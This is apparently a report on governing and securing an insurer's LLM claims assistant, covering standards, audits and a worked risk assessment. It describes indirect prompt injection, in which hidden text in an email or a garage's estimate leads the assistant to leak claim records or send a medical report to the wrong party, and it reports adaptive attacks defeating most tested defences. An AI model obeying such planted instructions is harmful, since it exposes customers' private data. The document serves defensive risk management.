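In the sample overlay, NIST asks for minimum access rights for users, services, models and pipelines (the automated steps that move data through an AI system). The underlying catalogue also requires periodic reviews of privileges, at an interval the insurer must choose. This is more thorough than ETSI's provision, but the sample text applies to predictive AI.

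The Cloud Security Alliance says that every party should have only the access it needs and that each AI account should have an owner. Its role-based guidance also separates some of the vendor's tasks from the insurer's.

Any of these documents would lead the insurer to remove the email connector's power to delete messages, but none settles whether the assistant may search other customers' claims. Least privilege limits access to what the task needs, so the answer depends on how the insurer defines the task. To answer one driver's email, the assistant needs only that driver's records. If it must also spot fraud, it arguably needs the whole database, and ETSI's provision would allow that after a risk assessment. The head of claims should have to approve the task description before engineers set the permissions, because a vague one can justify almost any access.

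### How a voluntary standard becomes binding

The simplest way to make a voluntary standard binding is to put it in a contract. If an insurer's contract requires a vendor to follow EN 304 223, failing to do so is a breach, even though no law requires it. Under the standard, a firm that works with an external provider must carry out due diligence and should ensure that the provider follows the standard too. Public buyers can also bind their suppliers this way. US agencies must apply SP 800-53, so they often include its controls in contracts with companies that host their data.

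A law can also refer to standards without naming one. Under Article 28 of DORA, the insurer may contract only with ICT suppliers that comply with appropriate information security standards. If the service supports a critical or important function, then before signing the insurer must also consider whether the supplier uses the most up-to-date and highest-quality standards. ISO/IEC 27001 is an obvious candidate. As standards for AI become established, an insurer may find it harder to defend choosing an AI vendor that follows none of them.

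Supervisors' guidance can have a similar effect through the questions examiners ask. The US bank regulator OCC (2026) has given its examiners a framework for evaluating banks' use of AI, with sections on permitted use, vendors, cyber security and testing. The framework doesn't cover insurers. A bank that expects an examiner to ask what its AI agents may do has a strong reason to document this, and a recognised standard gives it a structure for doing so.

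The label "European Standard" can suggest more legal force than a document has. National standards bodies, not firms, had until 30 September 2026 to adopt ETSI's EN 304 223 and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The Estonian catalogue entry for EN 304 223 lists no directive or regulation that the standard supports, so following it does not create a legal presumption that a firm complies with the EU AI Act.

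### Cyber security under the EU AI Act

That presumption comes only from a harmonised standard. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write one in support of a law, then publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The standard is voluntary, but a provider that chooses another method must show that it meets the law.

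Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their life. Its fifth paragraph requires them to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting their weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against corrupted training data, tampered components, inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. The article does not name prompt injection, but a hidden instruction that changes what an assistant does fits its general description of an attack.

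CEN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), numbered prEN 18282, is the draft standard meant to support this provision. It covers how to identify assets, weaknesses and threats, choose measures, test them and document the results. For most kinds of attack, it sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the attack. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another one and justify the choice in its technical documentation. The standard leaves ordinary IT security to other documents, so it could not replace ISO/IEC 27001.

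The draft defines both direct prompt injection and indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction arrives inside a document or web page. But its measures against poisoning, manipulated inputs, confidentiality attacks and model flaws fill about 11 pages, while the part on threats to generative models fills about one. Some of those 11 pages will also apply to LLMs, but a vendor worried about instructions hidden in white text in a garage's estimate may find less help than they would expect from the title.

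CEN sent the draft to its national members for comment on 7 May 2026. The draft's catalogue entry lists it as not harmonised, so a vendor that follows it today may be well prepared but gains no presumption of conformity. A related CEN standard, *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, is further along, as its formal vote closed in June. It is intended mainly for companies that supply high-risk AI.

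The original AI Act would have applied Article 15 to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone this. The main dates for cyber security are now:

| Date | What applies | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duty to protect general-purpose models with systemic risk (broadly, the most capable ones) and their physical infrastructure | Model providers |
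| 2 August 2026 | Commission's power to enforce that duty | Model providers |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III | Providers of those systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | Providers of those systems |

The duty on general-purpose models already applies, so it may bind the company behind the claims assistant's model. It mainly concerns protecting the model itself, for example against theft, and a model protected in this way can still follow instructions in a malicious email.

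The claims assistant is probably not high-risk. Annex III's entry for insurance covers AI that assesses risks and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance, which does not include handling a claim for car damage. Article 15 would therefore not apply, though the vendor could still choose to follow prEN 18282, which CEN says can also apply to other systems.

A new use can make the insurer itself responsible for meeting Article 15 once it applies. Suppose its health division starts using the assistant to read applicants' medical reports and suggest premiums, although the vendor sold it only for claims. The assistant's purpose would then be high-risk, and the act would treat the insurer as the provider because the insurer made the change. The staff request form for new uses of AI tools should include a question about whether the use would have this effect.

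### Whether there are too many documents

Security teams have good reason to complain about duplication, because the documents repeat the same instructions to limit access, keep records and check suppliers. A vendor that sells to five insurers might have to describe the same email connector in five formats, which leaves less time to make it safer.

In Bregkou's comparison of the AI Controls Matrix with other frameworks, ISO/IEC 42001 fully covers 145 of the matrix's 247 controls (59%), partly covers 97 and has no counterpart for five. The AI Act fully covers 50 and has no counterpart for 85. The Cloud Security Alliance made these judgements about its own product. They show how much of the matrix each framework covers, not the reverse, so a firm that adopted all 247 controls could still fail to meet ISO/IEC 42001 or the AI Act.

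Overlap also doesn't mean that one document can replace the other. An auditor can use ISO/IEC 42001 to check whether the insurer has a working process for managing AI risks, but an engineer configuring a database account needs something closer to the matrix. AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents, has no counterpart for 104 of the matrix's controls, but it deliberately leaves 97 of those to general security standards because they concern matters such as buildings and staff devices.

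This division of labour is a good reason to have several documents, but not for them to use different terms. The insurer is a System Operator in ETSI's terms, an AI customer in the Cloud Security Alliance's and a deployer under the AI Act. The vendor is a Developer, an application provider and a provider, respectively. Participants in NIST's workshop were right to ask for consistent terms, and the switch from "AI" to "SI" in US documents makes the problem worse.

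The insurer can avoid much of the repeated work by keeping one list of its controls and noting which provisions each one satisfies. A test showing that the email connector rejects unknown addresses could then serve as evidence for ISO/IEC 27001, EN 304 223 and the matrix. If a document changes, the insurer only has to update the references and check for new provisions.

Cost will also influence which standards a small firm uses. ETSI's standard is free to download, while the German edition of the draft for the AI Act, DIN's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), costs at least €149.80. An insurer that already has an ISO/IEC 27001 management system could add the claims assistant to that system's scope, require the vendor to meet EN 304 223 and use the matrix to fill in missing detail. It could wait for NIST's overlays on LLM assistants and agents, and would need prEN 18282 only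 if it planned a high-risk use or wanted a stricter benchmark for its vendor.

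## Turning a reported threat into a control

Even if a threat report ranks prompt injection first and a standard requires the insurer to limit what the claims assistant can reach, an engineer still has to decide how to set up the email connector. The insurer reaches that decision by taking one threat at a time through a fixed procedure. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile COI Working Sessions* (2026), slides from an April meeting, describes starting with the use case, assessing its risks, choosing and tailoring controls, and then looking for gaps. OWASP's AI Exchange, a security guide, also includes steps for assigning responsibility and verifying what suppliers are responsible for.

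The threat here is a malicious email that misleads the claims assistant into disclosing claim records. The insurer's own figures are invented for illustration.

### Writing the scenario

"Prompt injection" is too broad for a risk register, the list in which a firm records its risks and what it has decided about them. Nobody could design a test for such an entry or tell whether the risk had materialised. The insurer could write this instead:

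*An outsider without a login emails the claims mailbox. Text in the email or an attachment misleads the assistant into looking up other customers' claims and sending them to an outside address.*

Engineering adds that the assistant's database account can read 100,000 claim records and that the email connector can write to any address. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, cites a similar weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot. The flaw, called EchoLeak, could let an attacker extract data without the user doing anything.

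A misleading email could also make the assistant write a false summary, leading a handler to reject a valid claim. This risk belongs in a separate entry because it needs different controls.

### Estimating the likelihood

Let p be the chance that one malicious email succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, the chance that all n emails fail is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one success is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n.

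| Malicious emails | p = 2% | p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 18% | 5% |
| 50 | 64% | 22% |
| 200 | 98% | 63% |

Suppose the insurer expects 200 malicious emails a year. A defence that reduces p from 2% to 0.5% stops three quarters of the successful attacks, but the insurer is still more likely than not to suffer at least one that year. To bring the yearly chance of a successful attack below 10%, p would have to fall to about 0.05%, or one success in 1,900 attempts.

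The formula treats the attempts as independent, but adaptive attackers learn from each one. Suppose there are 50 types of malicious email, and one type always works while the other 49 never do. The average p is 2%, so the formula gives a 64% chance of at least one success in 50 attempts. An attacker who tries each type once is certain to succeed, and can then keep sending the one that works.

The formula can also overestimate an attacker's success. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical interface. Without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached that level after about eight. In some test cases, the attack probably could not succeed however often it was repeated. The formula is therefore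 a rough guide, useful mainly for showing how quickly repeated attempts raise the chance of success, even when p is small.

### Estimating the loss

The insurer puts the cost of a leaked record at €50, and assumes that the first successful email exposes every record within reach and that staff then switch the assistant off. Expected loss is the chance of a success multiplied by what it would cost. The insurer compares the present arrangement with one in which the assistant can open only the claim that the email is about:

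| Records within reach | Loss if an attack succeeds | Expected yearly loss, p = 2% | Expected yearly loss, p = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | €5 million | €4.9 million | €3.2 million |
| 1 | €50 | €49 | €32 |

The better defence cuts the expected loss by about a third. Limiting the assistant to one record cuts it by a factor of 100,000, even if the model is as easy to fool as before.

That factor overstates the benefit, since any leak costs money to investigate and report. If this adds €20,000 per incident, the expected loss at p = 2% falls from about €4.9 million to about €20,000, still a 250-fold reduction. If nobody notices the first leak, the attacker can also keep collecting records one at a time. At p = 2%, 200 emails would yield four records on average.

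The insurer should base these estimates on its own records. Cross gives $5.89 million as the average cost of a breach caused by prompt injection and attributes the figure to IBM, but an average for other firms doesn't show what the insurer's own assistant could reveal.

### How well defences have held up in tests

Whether the insurer should spend its money on lowering p depends partly on how far p can fall. Many published tests make defences look stronger than they are because they use a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against attackers who adapted to each one. The original tests of most of these defences found attack success rates near zero, but the new rate was above 90% for most of them. Two defences that add instructions or markings to the model's input let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks but more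 than 95% of the adaptive ones.

These results apply to determined attackers. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power, tested each defence by itself and did not measure how much effort an attack takes. A criminal who sends the same email to a thousand insurers may succeed much less often, but an insurer with 100,000 claim records is worth some effort to attack.

Later work found a similar gap. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that defences with low failure rates against fixed attacks failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones, in tests on a small open model. *RAISED* (2026), an October paper on a new defence, claims robustness only against fixed attacks. Its authors also tried an adaptive attack tool, but it never received enough feedback to improve its attempts, so they did not count its failure as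 evidence for their defence. The same standard is a good one to apply to a vendor's test report.

Newer models are harder to fool. Digital Applied (2026) quotes Anthropic's results for adaptive attacks on coding tasks, which succeeded 2.09% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.41% of the time against Claude Fable 5. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) announced that the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests. Because those tests could no longer reveal much, OpenAI had trained a model to attack its other models. According to Cross, OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99% on direct attacks but 97.13% on indirect ones, such as the instruction in the garage's estimate.

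However, *FrontierBreach*, a benchmark of office tasks from the security vendor PromptArmor, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider. A model's score on one kind of task may also be a poor guide to its score on another. Claude Opus 4.6 often failed with a graphical interface but resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. None of these figures measures p for an assistant that reads car repair estimates.

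Checks outside the model have done better in at least one comparison. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an automated attacker made more than 20,000 attacks on nine defence set-ups, learning from its failures over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that did not fail was a check in ordinary application code, which inspected each response before delivery and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. However, the testers had planted the secrets themselves, and a known secret is easier to recognise than a medical report that the model has reworded.

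### OWASP's advice to limit the damage

OWASP reaches a similar conclusion in its 2026 list. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP recommends assuming, when designing the system, that attackers will eventually get past the model's defences, and restricting what the model may do and where its output may go. In OWASP's announcement, Steve Wilson describes this as "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and putting enforceable controls around it.

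The arithmetic supports this advice for the disclosure scenario. The insurer can't measure p precisely, and p may change with the next model version. But the insurer sets the number of records the assistant can reach, and its engineers can check that limit without knowing how the model works.

The advice is less useful when the harm comes from a person acting on what the assistant writes. If a fooled assistant writes a false summary of a single claim and the handler rejects the claim because of it, restricting database access won't help the driver. The handler needs to compare the summary with the policy, or the insurer has to make the model harder to fool. Limits can also contain bugs, and they stop the assistant from checking for fraud across claims. The insurer could give those checks to a separate system that searches the whole database but can't send email.

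Filters are still worth having because they stop crude attacks, and each blocked email gives the security team a chance to notice that someone is trying. But the insurer shouldn't use a filter to justify leaving 100,000 records accessible.

### Selecting the controls

A control catalogue gives the insurer general requirements, such as least access, which it then has to turn into settings for this assistant. It chooses four controls:

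- **Limited lookup.** Ordinary code identifies the claim from the email thread and the sender's verified address, and the database returns only that claim. The model can't choose a different claim number.
- **Restricted recipients.** The connector sends email only to addresses already in the claim file, and the assistant can't add one.
- **Human approval.** A handler approves every outgoing attachment.
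- **Filtering and alerts.** The vendor scans incoming text, and the insurer's security team receives an alert whenever the assistant attempts a forbidden lookup or email.

The first two work only if the code behind them makes the decision. Red Hat, a software company, recommends that tools verify authorisation independently and never treat the model as the authority. It warns that guardrails become brittle if the model has broad, permanent credentials. The insurer should therefore restrict the database account itself rather than instruct the model to open only one claim.

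### The Agent Control Standard

Firms usually have to build such limits separately for each product. The Agent Control Standard is an attempt to create a common way to enforce them while an agent runs. The first public version, 0.1.0, came out on 27 May 2026, according to Fogel (2026), writing for Pillar, a security company that helped found the project. The project has since become part of OWASP.

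OWASP's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* defines how agent platforms provide hooks, which are points where other software can intervene in what the agent is doing. A firm writes a policy stating what agents may do, and the software applies it at those points. The policy is meant to be portable, so the insurer could use the same rules for assistants from two vendors. Before the claims assistant sends an email, for example, the platform would pass the planned action to a separate checking program, which would compare the recipient with the claim file and could block the message.

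The standard also covers records of what an agent did and why, and an up-to-date list of its components. The list could help the insurer notice when the vendor changes the model or adds a tool.

The standard is still at an early stage. *Agent Control Standard*, a copy of the project's introductory file, leaves an important feature to the last stage of its plan, when the common protocols between agents and tools will be extended to support denying or modifying an action. The insurer should therefore ask the vendor to demonstrate a blocked email rather than accept a statement that the product supports the standard. The vendor has to install the hooks, which enforce only the rules that somebody has written. The file calls the checking program a "Guardian Agent", and if that program is itself an LLM, an attacker may be able to fool it too. Fixed rules are safer for a check as simple as whether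 an address is in the claim file.

Microsoft publishes a separate Agent Control Specification, also abbreviated to ACS, so a contract should give the full name of whichever one it requires.

### Naming owners, setting a pass mark and testing

The head of claims owns the risk, but each control also needs an owner who keeps it working. For corrective work, the Cloud Security Alliance advises firms to assign specific people or teams, set deadlines, test whether the fix worked and keep the results from before and after the fix. Engineering owns the limited lookup, the vendor owns the recipient rule and the filter, the claims team manager owns the approvals, and the CISO's staff own the alerts.

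The insurer sets the pass mark before the tests so that nobody can adjust it to fit the result. The system passes only if, in every test, it releases no other customer's record and sends nothing to an address outside the claim file.

Passing many tests does not rule out a substantial risk over repeated attempts. If n independent attempts all fail, the insurer can be 95% confident only that p is below about 3/n, because (1 − p)^n falls to 5% at roughly that value. After 600 clean tests, p could still be as high as 0.5%, which would mean a 63% chance of at least one success in 200 attempts.

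The insurer therefore runs two sets of tests. In the first, testers send 600 malicious emails and revise them as they learn what works. In the second, engineers send 400 forbidden requests directly to the connectors, as if the model had already been fooled. They try other customers' claim numbers, unknown addresses and malformed requests. Because the connectors follow fixed rules, engineers can cover each rule with a manageable number of cases, which they can't do for everything an attacker might write to the model.

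Suppose the model follows the instructions in nine of the 600 emails, or 1.5%. The connectors block all nine attempts to reach other customers' records, as well as all 400 direct requests. But the testers also find that a hidden instruction in a garage's estimate can make the assistant send the driver's own medical report to the garage, because the garage's address is in the claim file. A handler has to approve the attachment, but a busy one might approve it without reading it.

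### Accepting or refusing the remaining risk

The head of claims now has to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. Suppose the board lets the head of claims accept an expected loss of up to €50,000 a year, provided no single attack could expose more than ten people's records. The second limit is necessary because a very unlikely leak of 100,000 records could have a small expected loss.

The insurer cautiously assumes that every email that fools the model leaks one record. At p = 1.5%, the chance of at least one leak in 200 attempts is 95%. With a cost of €20,050 per leak, the expected loss is about €19,000. Both figures are within the board's limits, so the head of claims may accept the risk or first require a rule that medical reports never go to garages, which would be cheap and would close the gap the testers found. In this example, they accept the risk for a month while the vendor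 adds that rule.

| Field | Register entry |
|---|---|
| Risk | An outsider's email misleads the claims assistant into sending claim records to someone not entitled to them |
| System tested | Claims assistant with its email and database connectors, on a named model version |
| Risk owner | Head of claims |
| Before controls | 200 attempts a year at p = 2%; 98% chance of a leak; 100,000 records; expected loss €4.9 million |
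| Controls and owners | Limited lookup (engineering); restricted recipients and filter (vendor); approval of attachments (claims team manager); alerts (CISO's staff) |
| Pass mark | No other customer's record leaves, and nothing goes to an address outside the claim file |
| Test result | Passed; model obeyed 9 of 600 emails, connectors blocked all 9 attempts and all 400 direct requests |
| Residual risk | 95% chance of a leak; one record per leak; expected loss €19,000 |
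| Decision | Accepted until 8 January 2027; vendor to block medical reports to garages by then |
| Reopen if | The model, a connector or a permission changes, or an alert shows a successful attack |

If one of the 400 direct requests had returned another customer's file, the assistant would have missed the pass mark. The head of claims should then refuse to accept the risk and have engineering disconnect the assistant from outgoing email until the connector passes.

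### Crosswalks and matching by name

The insurer may want to show that these four controls also satisfy the standards it follows. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. An analyst can look up excessive agency, find the related controls in a framework the insurer already uses and check whether any are missing.

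The main danger is treating two controls as equivalent because they have similar names. Forrester, a research firm, cautions that controls in different frameworks often share the same wording, even though the context can differ. The insurer might already meet an "access control" requirement because its handlers log in with a password and a code. If a crosswalk links that requirement to excessive agency, someone could mark the risk as covered even though the assistant's account can still read all 100,000 records.

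For each match, the insurer should record which test result satisfies both requirements. The 400 direct requests, for example, are good evidence for a rule on the assistant's permissions but irrelevant to a rule about staff passwords. Counting the matches doesn't show whether any firm's version of a control works. Forrester reports that 80% of the 39 controls in its own framework map to at least four other frameworks, which shows only that those controls cover common subjects.

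### Copied rankings and outdated tests

OWASP's list of ten risks is more useful for checking whether anything is missing from the insurer's risk register than for ranking the risks in it. The practitioners who voted on the list's order don't know the insurer's systems, and the tenth risk may be the one the insurer has to fix first.

Official priorities need the same caution. Commenters on the draft Cyber AI Profile asked NIST to explain its priority levels and how it had assigned them. At the April session, NIST presented four options, including adding a fourth level and dropping the priorities. A firm that had copied the numbers into its register would have had to explain choices that NIST was reconsidering.

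A register entry can also go out of date when the model changes. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result so far on an outside prompt injection benchmark, but that it scored between two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on tests of coding and computer-use safety. The insurer therefore can't assume that a model update will improve its own results.

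The Cloud Security Alliance wants firms to be able to reassess risks on a regular schedule and whenever they deploy a new model. For the claims assistant, testers would repeat the 600 emails and write some new ones, because the original emails exploited weaknesses in the old model. The 400 direct requests remain valid as long as the connectors and permissions stay the same.

### Whether to put numbers on the risk

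The case against numerical estimates is strong. The insurer's figure of 200 malicious emails a year is a guess, and p came from tests that its own staff and vendor designed. Multiplying these two guesses gives a figure that looks more reliable than either. A manager who wants approval can choose a lower p, and few board members will be able to object. The calculation also counts only the insurer's costs, so it might include just €50 for the loss of control of a medical report, even if the claimant lost their job as a result.

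Many firms rate risks as high, medium or low instead. This is quicker and avoids false precision, but the ratings rest on the same guesses and make them harder to challenge. Two managers can agree on "medium" when one is thinking of a leak every year and the other of a leak every 20 years. Ratings also can't show that limiting the records within reach reduces the risk far more than a better filter does. With numbers, anyone who doubts the figure of 200 emails can replace it with 1,000 and see what changes.

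A reasonable compromise is to use a range for p and check whether the decision changes across it. If p is anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, the expected loss is between €0.9 million and €5 million with 100,000 records within reach, and between about €3,600 and €20,000 with one record within reach. The insurer should limit the assistant's access at any p in this range, so it doesn't need a better estimate to decide. To keep the old access and stay within the €50,000 limit, it would need fewer than one malicious email in 20,000 to succeed, and showing that would take about 60,000 tests with no successful attack.

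## Audits, certificates and evidence that governance works

The insurer's register entry relies on two controls that the vendor runs, the recipient rule and the filter. The tests behind that entry covered one version of the assistant over a short period. The insurer needs further assurance that the vendor keeps both controls working for the rest of the year. Vendors offer such assurance in several forms, and customers often conclude more from them than the evidence supports. There is also little evidence on whether firms with more of this governance suffer less harm.

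### What an assessor examines

An assessor can ask whether a control exists, whether its design suits the risk, and whether it worked throughout a period. One example is the rule that the assistant may email only addresses in the claim file. The assessor checks that the rule exists by having the vendor open the connector's settings. The assessor judges the design by asking whether the rule would prevent the harm if it worked exactly as written. In the insurer's tests it did not, because the garage's address was in the claim file, so the assistant could email the driver's medical report to the garage.

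The third question takes the most work because the assessor needs records from the past. Suppose an engineer switched the rule off for three days in a six-month period to fix a fault. If the assessor checks 25 random emails from those six months, there is a 66% chance that none is from those three days. The connector's change history would show the gap, so the choice of evidence can matter more than the size of the sample.

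Accountants answer the second and third questions in SOC 2 reports, following standards set by the AICPA, their US professional body. A Type 1 report covers the design of a company's controls on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. These reports are common in software sales, and some are poor. The Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* describes software vendors that promise a report within weeks or even hours, and accountants who may take the client's word instead of testing the controls as they should. KPMG warns that automated compliance platforms may confirm only that a control exists.

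The AICPA has told the accountants who review other firms' work to look for copying between SOC 2 reports. According to the Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), a reviewer who sees warning signs may compare about five reports from different partners at one firm. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are identical for every client, the work does not meet professional standards. A customer with only one vendor's report can't make this comparison, but it can check whether the tests mention anything specific to the vendor's product.

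Zeltser points out that the audited company chooses its own auditor and decides which systems the report covers. Even with a careful auditor, the claims vendor could leave the email connector out of scope and still receive a clean report.

### Four forms of assurance

| Form | Evidence collected | What it covers | What a customer may wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment questionnaire | The vendor's own answers | The product as the vendor describes it that day | Somebody checked the answers |
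| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An outside auditor's review of policies, records and interviews | The AI management system within a stated scope | The product resists attacks |
| STAR for AI listing | A questionnaire at Level 1, plus an outside audit at Level 2 | The AI service named in the listing | Every listing involves an outside audit |
| Outside security test | Results of attacks on a running system | One version and configuration, and the attacks tried | Later versions and untested connectors are safe |

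Vendors use the Cloud Security Alliance's AI-CAIQ questionnaire to describe how they meet each control in the AI Controls Matrix. It is useful mainly because it commits the vendor to specific statements that a customer can test or write into the contract. But a vendor may honestly answer "yes" to a question about least access without having checked what its email connector can do.

For ISO/IEC 42001 certification, an accredited body audits the vendor's management system and returns for periodic checks. The auditor might confirm that the vendor assessed the risk of prompt injection, assigned an owner and reviewed the result, but the audit doesn't include testing the product with a malicious email. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes the certificate as showing that the management system exists, and offers the AI Controls Matrix as a way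 to add specific security controls.

A UK survey of general cybersecurity shows that a firm can have a certified security process and still lack some basic protections. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) includes 53 organisations that had ISO/IEC 27001 certification but not Cyber Essentials, a government-backed certificate for five basic technical controls, such as firewalls and prompt updates. Of these organisations, 42% said they met only some of the five controls. That percentage is rough because it represents about 22 organisations describing themselves.

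### The levels of STAR for AI

STAR for AI is the Cloud Security Alliance's assurance scheme, with a public registry of participating services. At Level 1, the vendor publishes its completed questionnaire. It can also earn an extra badge by submitting its answers to Valid-AI-ted, an automated tool that uses an LLM to grade each answer and sends the scores privately to the vendor. When the Cloud Security Alliance introduced the tool for cloud questionnaires, members could resubmit without limit and other companies could resubmit up to ten times. Resubmitting may well improve the answers, but the LLM grades what the vendor wrote and has no access to the product, so a vendor could pass on a later attempt by describing the same product more fully.

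Level 2 involves an outside auditor. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* lists four routes: ISO/IEC 27001, ISO/IEC 42001, both standards together, or SOC 2. Each also requires a questionnaire that has passed the automated check. For the ISO routes, the Alliance's *Submission Guide* (2026) requires the auditor to submit, which makes it harder for a vendor to post a certificate it doesn't hold.

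The date of a Level 2 listing also matters because the assessment requirements have changed. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* explains that the first version, from November 2025, required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a scored questionnaire. An auditor examined the vendor's management system, but only software graded the answers about specific controls. The Alliance's *Requirements for Bodies Providing STAR for AI Certification*, published in March 2026, has certification bodies assess the matrix as part of the ISO audit. A customer should therefore ask which controls a person tested and when.

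### A certified company with a compromised release

LiteLLM makes a gateway that connects software to more than 100 models. According to TechInformed, it advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 certification on its website. On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of its software package, designed to steal cloud credentials and database passwords. They were available for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM traced the breach to a compromised security scanner in its release build system, and said that long-lived credentials stored in that system had made the damage worse.

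A customer who had taken the certificates as evidence that each new version was safe to install would have been wrong. But the incident doesn't prove that the certificates were false, because no audit guarantees that a company will never suffer a breach, and the auditors may not have examined the release system.

An anonymous post accused Delve, a compliance company that had reportedly handled LiteLLM's earlier certification, of issuing fake SOC 2 reports. Delve denied this and said that independent auditors issue the reports. LiteLLM decided to repeat its certification with another compliance company, and LiteLLM's *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* announced that an independent auditor had completed the SOC 2 part.

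### What the claims vendor's documents establish

Suppose the claims vendor sends the insurer four items in December: a completed questionnaire, an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a link to its Level 1 listing with the automated badge, and a summary of an outside security test. The certificate's scope is "design and development of document-processing software", which leaves out running the service. The testers attacked the handlers' screen in May, before the vendor added the email connector in July and the model changed in September.

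The pack's only evidence for the recipient rule is the vendor's own statement that the rule exists. The insurer has better evidence of the rule's design from its 400 direct requests to the connectors, but nobody has shown that the rule stayed on between July and December. The insurer should ask for the connector's current settings, its change history since July and a list of the emails it blocked. The vendor can produce these easily, and they would be better evidence that the rule stayed on than another certificate.

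It should also ask for the full test report instead of the summary. The report should show whether the testers put instructions inside attachments, whether they adapted after failures, which findings remain open and whether anyone retested the fixes. Next year's contract could also require a SOC 2 Type 2 report that names the email connector as part of the system.

The vendor may also point to the model provider's credentials. Anthropic, for example, has posted its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate in the STAR registry, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. Such a certificate covers the provider's own management system, so it isn't evidence about how the vendor wrote its application or what the connector may send.

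### Policies and the use of agents

Good governance documents would matter less if well-governed firms suffered as many incidents as others. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) reports a survey that seems relevant to this question. The alliance collected 300 online responses from IT and security professionals in summer 2025. Google paid for the project and helped write the questionnaire, and the alliance's analysts interpreted the data.

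Respondents said security teams led the protection of AI in 53% of organisations, though people who work in security may overstate their own department's role. Among organisations with comprehensive AI policies, 46% reported early use of agents, compared with 25% of those with partial guidelines and 12% of those still developing a policy. Organisations with comprehensive policies were also more likely to have tried AI for security work, at 70%, compared with 43% and 39% of the other two groups respectively.

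These figures don't measure incidents. The survey links policies to the adoption of agents, and a firm that adopts agents early has more ways to suffer a breach. It's also unclear whether policies lead to adoption or adoption leads to policies. An insurer might write a full policy and then feel able to deploy a claims assistant, or it might deploy the assistant first and write the policy because its regulator asked for one. Company size could also explain the link, since a large bank has both lawyers to write policies and engineers to build agents.

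Even a survey that asked about incidents could mislead, because firms with good governance keep logs and read them, so they find more of their own breaches. If one insurer discovers three leaks and another suffers ten without noticing, the survey would record three for the first and none for the second. The word "predictor" in the title refers to a statistical association and doesn't imply that policies cause safety.

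### IBM's figures on access controls

The Ponemon Institute, a research company, studied breaches at 602 organisations between March 2025 and February 2026 (IBM, 2026). IBM, which sells security products, sponsored and analysed the study. Emerging Europe's *Policy without control* (2026) adds that the sample covered 16 countries and regions and was not random, and that the researchers thought it leaned towards firms with more mature security programmes.

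About 21% of the 602 organisations had a security incident involving an AI model or application, up from 13% in the previous year's sample. Of the organisations that had an incident, 92% (roughly 116 of 126) lacked proper AI access controls, according to IBM's *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge* (2026). The 92% figure does not apply to all 602 organisations.

It also needs a baseline, because if 92% of all firms lacked these controls, the finding would mean nothing. Across the whole sample, 40% said they used access controls on AI models and data, so 60% did not. If both questions measured the same thing, the approximate numbers would be:

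| | AI incident | No AI incident | Share with an AI incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had access controls | 10 | 231 | 4% |
| Lacked them | 116 | 245 | 32% |

There are good reasons to doubt the eightfold difference. The questions may not match, since a firm can use some access controls and still lack "proper" ones. Staff are also likely to judge their controls inadequate after an attack, while a firm with the same settings and no attack may think its controls are fine. Some firms in the bottom row may use little AI and so have neither controls nor anything to attack, which would make the controls look less useful than they are. The study included only organisations that had suffered some kind of breach, so it can't show how often firms with and without controls avoid one.

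The direction is still plausible, because limiting access reduces what an attacker can reach. The causes IBM reported also support it. Compromised connections, applications or plug-ins accounted for 27% of the AI incidents, and badly configured cloud services for another 27%. If those shares hold for the insurer's suppliers, an assessor should spend more time on the vendor's connectors and hosting than on its policy documents.

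### Unapproved AI and missing policies

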